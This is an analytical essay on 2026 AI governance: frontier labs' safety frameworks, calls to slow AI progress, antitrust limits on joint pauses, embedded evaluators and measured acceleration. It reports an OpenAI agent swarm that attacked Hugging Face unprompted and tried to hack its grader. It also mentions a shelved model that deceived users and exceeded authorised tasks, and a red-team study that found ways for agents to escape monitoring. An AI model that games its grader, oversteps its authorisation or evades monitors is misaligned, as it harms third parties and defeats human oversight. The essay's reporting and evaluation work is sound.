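Even if the model is imminent, the appendix probably doesn't require a delay. The leading developers are too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. Anthropic would also struggle to show that all of them can contain the risk, since no company got better than a D+ for existential safety. The last row of the table therefore probably applies. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and on 30 November it announced a six-week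 delay to its next model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The episode also showed how competition hinders verification. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. It calculated from that version's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that defines the threshold. It also thought the public version understated the acceleration. It could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it intended the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but rivals would need some of that information to judge whether Anthropic was keeping its conditional promises.

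### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders expected competition to improve safety as well as threaten it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to copy its responsible practices because those practices attract talented people. When a candidate accepts a job because of a good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the media.

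The dates on which companies adopted and weakened their frameworks give a rough test:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes one |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes one, days before the Seoul summit |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish theirs, just before the deadline set in Seoul |
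| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge to pause |

OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months, as Amodei's theory predicts. But METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea in 2023, and the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. Any of these could have influenced OpenAI. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the government deadline is the better explanation, though they might have rejected it if three competitors had not already shown that a framework was practical.

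The Future of Life Institute still urges Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks. If developers publish them mainly to attract staff and customers, that would help explain why these four haven't, because a company in Hangzhou or Paris loses few recruits to Anthropic. The pressure to publish would then be weakest on the developers Anthropic worries about when it says that the least careful will set the pace.

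The best evidence for the theory may come from legislation. GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Laws like these also bind companies that Anthropic's example did not sway.

The later weakening is harder to reconcile with the idea that the best company pulls up the rest. Of the eight companies graded in both editions of the index, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same, though seven months is a short period and the graders may have become stricter. A leader's example can also discourage others from making commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports critics asking why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

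Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, so the critics rely more on how employees described it than on its text. Those descriptions still matter because people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or opposed stricter laws, because of them.

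Anthropic's defenders can argue that a pledge to pause alone was not worth keeping. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. The new policy also requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and METR's criticism of the August report shows that these reviewers can be blunt.

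But this defence is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If rivals reliably copy Anthropic's good practices, a pause by Anthropic should have some chance of spreading, and the pledge was more valuable than the company now says. The record fits better with rivals copying only the practices that demand little of them. In that case the pledge was indeed weak, but the theory is also weak where it is needed most. Rivals did adopt pledges to pause, but according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or voided theirs, while keeping the frameworks themselves.

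Amodei also concedes that the theory works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. OpenAI's founders had the same problem with Google in 2015. Amodei says the theory has not changed, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he now asks for legislation to slow the frontier down.

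## July–September 2026: Rival companies call for a slower pace

By June 2026, four months after dropping its pledge to pause alone, Anthropic was considering a pause with others. In an essay about AI that builds its own successors, it discussed slowing down or temporarily stopping if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. No leading developer had made such an offer in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's wording as "we expect that we would", which predicts what Anthropic would do but does not promise it.

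### The employees' statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted people to have that option because the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control.

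The signatories blamed competition for the lack of restraint. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone.

Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines Lab signed. Mark Chen of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta also signed. A year earlier, Chen had compared Meta's hiring of his colleagues, including Zhao, to a burglary. None of the 20 people at the top of the list worked for Elon Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI.

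An employee's signature does not bind an employer, but it can help in an assurance game, where each company will hold back if it expects the others to. John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that everyone else has it. A researcher who privately wants a slowdown learns from the list of signatures that people at rival companies want the means to arrange one.

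Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Schulman partly agreed, and wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That summer, developers also had to consider an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a swarm of agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

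Other developers could learn about the attack from an investigation that the evaluator METR published on 26 August and that Amodei cited in his essay. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI seems to have kept the incident to itself for many months. Even a public report may have to leave out details that would help attackers, including any that another developer could use to find the same fault in its own agents. OpenAI could share such details privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but had no duty to.

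Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this attack had happened to it. He could have presented the attack as a reason to buy from Anthropic rather than a competitor.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI's threat to humanity. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

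His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period runs until September 2027, but because Amodei wrote only that this could happen, a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

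His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | What Amodei proposed | Who was committed on 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside each frontier developer with continuing access close to that of an employee | Anthropic, joined by OpenAI later that day |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | Nobody |
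| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones | Nobody |

The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. At Anthropic they would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Amodei considered this step essential for verifying any promise about pace. The evaluators could supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's policy calls for, but only if those rivals let evaluators in too.

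ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked the possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

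He thought an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. He also argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time, which were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. That is a fair point about experiments, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to write shared safety rules and arrange independent checks, and developers could have done both without more capable models.

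### What the other leaders agreed to

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk replied first, writing "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening, "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward." He added, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct for meeting this critical ..."

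Berkowitz concluded that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", which goes further than what they said. Musk agreed with an essay but promised nothing, and Hassabis endorsed a direction but left the details open. Neither man made a commitment that his company's later actions could break.

Altman made one definite promise but set no date for it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. He had also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale can be expensive, so this decision is stronger evidence of sincerity than a post on X, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

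Musk's reply surprised many people. He had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk also founded xAI that year, so his support for a slowdown did not reliably indicate what his company would do.

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so their talks began before Amodei's essay appeared. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reported that he thought the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver for this work. Lehane did not include SpaceXAI among the companies involved.

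### What competitors may lawfully agree

Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations between competitors. He thought governments had to permit these conversations but did not have to take part in them. His concern was Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

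Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

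Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it. The other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have taken adequate precautions. The legal risk depends on what makes the other developers stop:

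| Version | Why the others stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with each other | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells it to stop | Easier to defend, but it may still work like a joint restriction |
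| Legal requirement | The law obliges them to | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Anthropic and many of the July signatories thought the safest version without a new law would not work. Felstead points out that a joint pause also needs commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating, and that each of these helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

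Arguing that the agreement makes people safer may not help. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

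The law could also make it harder for OpenAI to carry out the stop-and-assist clause in its Charter. OpenAI can decide on its own to stop competing without breaking Section 1. But it would presumably need the leading project's consent to assist it, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. The more precise that agreement was, the more it might expose both sides to a lawsuit.

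### Why OpenAI said it needed no exemption

Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He and Amodei may both have been right, because they may have meant different activities. Companies that compare safety tests or write common standards are not restricting output, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller supports OpenAI's position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

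An agreement on how fast to improve models is legally much riskier than shared safety work. Amodei's second step includes limits on that pace, and he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Lehane's statement is therefore reassuring about shared safety work, but it gives no reason to think the three companies could lawfully agree on a common pace.

Government guidance could help with the less dramatic kinds of cooperation. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that they issue new ones that would place good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into such guidance.

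On 18 September, before any exemption had been granted, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. They treated Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They argued that the talk of a waiver showed the companies knew the law might forbid their conduct. They did not claim that the companies' safety concerns were fake.

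The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies reached an agreement. Courts have refused to treat rivals as conspirators merely because they watch and react to each other, and neither Musk nor Hassabis promised to do anything in particular. But the companies have to make their restraint visible to reassure each other, and the suit shows that this can become evidence against them.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but no exemption had become law when the consumers sued. An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, and Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

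### Who would gain from a slowdown

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for new regulations, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some of the industry's critics agreed with the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

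They suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, which criticises Amodei's earlier proposals, compares such capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell a cheaper generic version. The objection is weaker against a voluntary slowdown by the leaders, because smaller rivals that did not slow down would catch up. It is stronger against costly requirements for every developer, since large companies could afford them more easily. Amodei did ask governments to require other frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators.

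Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic. He also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expected that an evaluator earning $80,000 alongside its staff would eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's own funders paid the evaluators a competitive salary, the evaluators would have a different reason to be lenient with the company.

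The evaluators' right to publish gives a company a reason not to ignore them. But Karpf is right that the company holds the power, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away.

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Alternatively, he suggested, it was an "election-season psyop", since the midterm elections were less than two months away.

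The dare was partly fair. Each company could lawfully slow down by itself, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for Washington before working on safety. But refusing to go first would not prove bad faith, because a company in an assurance game may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still fear that the others will not follow. A small unilateral step would be more informative than a full pause or another essay. Embedded evaluators are one such step, though they measure a company's pace without reducing it.

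Competition from China limits how much time the American companies can gain. Amodei admitted that if they slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers would pull ahead. If the lead is nine months, coordination among democracies could gain at most nine months, and less if the American companies wanted to stay in front. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so on these figures he would need China's cooperation, which he expected to be the hardest step. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley thought a slowdown would simply help an adversary. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having second thoughts about speed.

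Others thought the plan was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, but Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress "will still seem fast". If AI were improving three times as fast as in 2024 and the companies cut that rate by a third, it would still improve twice as fast as in 2024. That may be enough for someone who thinks safety research has only recently fallen behind, but not for someone who thought the 2024 pace was already reckless.

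### The White House accord

On 29 September AI companies signed a four-point White House accord. It was "morally binding" but set no penalty for violations, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps little else. Companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had taken a similar risk.

The lack of legal force also matters for antitrust. In Felstead's analysis, a law that requires developers to stop would protect them from Section 1, because they would have no choice. A company that slowed down alongside its rivals and cited a morally binding accord would still be acting voluntarily, and the next plaintiffs could use the accord as evidence of an agreement.

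## What the companies did after the call, to December 2026

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, two of the chief executives who called for a slower pace in September, also promised that Anthropic and OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Outsiders could check whether the companies did so.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis welcomed Amodei's essay without promising anything specific, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the three rivals who endorsed it that day. There is therefore no promise from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta to compare with what they did. Amodei wrote that the White House accord of 29 September "advocated similar steps across the industry", which is weaker than requiring them.

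He also wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so by his account it has started to keep its promise. The evaluators are better placed to say how close their access comes to an employee's. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that the company tolerates unwelcome findings.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made its promise harder to believe within three weeks. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating it independently at OpenAI's request. The two men are also listed first on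 the 2025 paper in which researchers from rival companies urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information" and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

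In a joint letter on 8 October, the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a news site. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

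Outsiders can't settle this, because employers often have good reasons to keep personnel evidence private and dismissed employees give their own side. But the dismissals could discourage other staff whoever is right. An employee who knows that a security guard walked METR's main contact out of the building has a reason to say less to the next evaluator.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI continued the work and signed a new agreement with METR in November.

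### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in this table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | What it examines | Main terms |
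|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
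| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

These are serious questions, and OpenAI chose organisations that could embarrass it. METR had done so in October, when it published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring. They found several, and also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they started their work. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which is good evidence that outside access can change what a developer does.

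The evaluators had published their own standard before OpenAI signed anything. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They included staff of METR and Transluce, who knew what the work required but also had an interest in generous access. Here are their five conditions beside OpenAI's agreements:

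| Condition | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | Mostly met by Transluce; doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations cover a range of risks | Partly met: four organisations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
| Evaluators publish freely, apart from narrow, temporary redactions | Not met by Transluce's or Apollo's terms |
| Companies cannot retaliate over unflattering findings | Partly met: Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's safety committee |
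| Evaluators have the access of senior staff who assess the same risks | Not met |

The doubt about Goodfire concerns its commercial relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thought the arrangement between the two companies looked much like contract work. It may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is likely to be a weaker check on OpenAI.

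Transluce's list of terms includes no protection against a lawsuit. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee that it could withhold, but it decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce may have some reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI.

### Who decides what the public learns

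The forum would let a company redact a report for a limited time to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo's terms are better in one respect, since OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

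Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee, which can halt a release if a result is dangerous, but competitors won't learn about that result. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators partly so that companies could verify each other's promises about pace, and a secret race would involve unreleased models. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could find that OpenAI had sped up and be unable to tell Anthropic.

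In September OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was to allow time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company rushed its tests, because attackers can't use that information.

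Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's advance approval, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the October dismissals, an employee with a complaint may not want the company to know about the conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

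Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She thought such conversations helped evaluators discover what they had missed.

### How much a narrow look can establish

Apollo set out to check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. One good counterexample can disprove such a claim, but finding none supports it only to the extent that the search was thorough.

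Suppose a model had attempted subversion three times, and Apollo could examine a random tenth of the records. The chance of missing all three attempts would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If Apollo could examine a random half, the chance would fall to 12.5 percent. These figures assume that Apollo would recognise any attempt it saw.

By 4 December Apollo was complaining about the scope of its assignment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The report is brief and secondhand, and the project has months to run, so OpenAI may yet widen access. Apollo had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their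 findings little weight.

OpenAI told critics that the industry had no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A company also has a fair reason to be careful with outsiders who may next work inside a competitor.

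None of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought they might well satisfy the accord. Altman set no deadline, so he has not yet broken his promise, and the 2027 assessment will be a better test of it.

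### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI held back a model 16 days after Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, though it did not present the decision as a response to Amodei's essay. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

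OpenAI ran the tests, disliked the results and gave up a launch, which is the opposite of cutting corners. But the sacrifice was limited. A company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice, since customers don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model.

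OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Slower releases protect the public from a bad model, but they don't necessarily slow development, because a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research. Such internal use made pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks

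On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, in a passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

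Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic gave up almost half of a typical lead. He said American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

These comparisons assume that the finished model will also be six weeks late, but it may not be. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, and better preparation might save time later. It also had a commercial reason to secure the weights, which are among its most valuable property. Still, Anthropic had not promised this delay in September, and its February policy probably did not require it, because that policy ties any duty to delay to what rivals are doing. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post,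 pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

It is too early to tell whether a rival will slow down in response to the delay. The delay began in November, but competitors could hardly respond until Amodei made it public, less than a week before 5 December. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 before the announcement, so the release is not evidence of how it will react. On the day of the announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman called for future limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, but this did not itself delay a model.

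### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a "first small step" towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

He thinks recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, though people treat it as either happening or not. At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data, and nobody finds that alarming. At the other, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei wrote that AI could not do this yet but might be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously. A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

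He proposed that legislation require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's voluntary period is 16 to 23 percent as long as that initial wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will be enough for AI to escape human control. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, while the waits Amodei wants in law would gain 12 to 18 months.

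Even 84 days is probably too high, as Häggström suspected, because Anthropic can keep doing research with its previous model during each wait. If research with that model goes half as fast as it would with the new one, a 14-day wait delays progress by only seven days, and the total delay over six generations would be 42 days. If the new model speeds up research by just 20 percent, each wait delays progress by little more than two days. The measure would matter most after a sudden jump in ability, which is also when a pause for study would be most useful.

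Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the destruction, whatever its rivals do. Others disagree about whether stopping alone would help. Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in favour of it.

Rivals can infer from the gap between 14 days and 60 that Anthropic, if it means what it says, would wait much longer if everyone had to do the same. Those are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. A public offer to wait 60 days as soon as named competitors did so would be a clearer test. But Anthropic's lawyers might object, because the consumers who sued in September treated Amodei's first essay as an offer to restrict competition.

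### The measured pace

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI released a rare measurement of its own progress. It is a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly the company's base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. At a loss of 1.0, the typical probability given to the actual next piece is 37 percent, and at 0.9 it is 41 percent. Perplexity expresses the loss as the number of equally likely options the model seems to be choosing between. It is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.7 at a loss of 1.0.

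METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

If OpenAI halved the rate at which its loss is falling, the loss would still fall three and a half times as fast as it did before 2026. OpenAI would have to slow by about 86 percent to return to the old pace. A two-week wait or a six-week delay looks small compared with that acceleration.

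But these figures don't show that the September call failed, because most of the acceleration happened before it, and one company's results on its own code are weak evidence about Anthropic or Google. A steady fall in loss doesn't produce a steady gain in useful or dangerous abilities. OpenAI seems to expect progress to speed up further, since it wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

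Mowshowitz called the publication "an excellent sign". If OpenAI keeps updating the numbers, outsiders might be able to see a future slowdown in them. Rivals can also see how fast OpenAI is moving, which could make them less careful, according to the 2013 race model. Anthropic had done the opposite when it redacted its August risk report.

### "Not a safe AI company"

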